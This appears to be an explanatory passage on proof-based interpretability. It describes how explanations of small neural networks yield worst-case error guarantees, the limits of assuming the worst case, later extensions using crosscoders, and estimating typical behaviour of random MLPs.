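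A wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. An overcomplicated explanation doesn't help either, since every calculation it requires makes the proof longer. With unlimited alignment maps, by contrast, the usual score doesn't count the calculations the map performs. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

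Assuming the worst is also the method's main weakness. Suppose 100 unexplained effects each add or subtract 1 at random. Their total is typically around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. Such errors multiply from one step to the next, and one of Gross and colleagues' error bounds was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a real network don't build up.

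Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) bounds the error of a network component that does clock arithmetic, in time proportional to the component's size. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare competing explanations of the same networks, which is more objective than judging which explanation sounds right. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs of better guarantees than earlier explanations did.

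People wrote these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The recipe gives useful bounds for some individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but none yet for a whole model. A large part of the error comes from features that interact within the same neuron. With a crosscoder trained to avoid such interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% without that training.

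Gross and colleagues had suggested estimating typical behaviour instead of proving what happens in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks with random weights. Its method calculates how each layer transforms the whole range of inputs, and for wide networks it estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on samples. The paper conjectures that a method of this kind can match any sampling-based estimate for trained networks too, given enough information about how training produced the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. An estimate of average behaviour would still not rule out a rare disaster.
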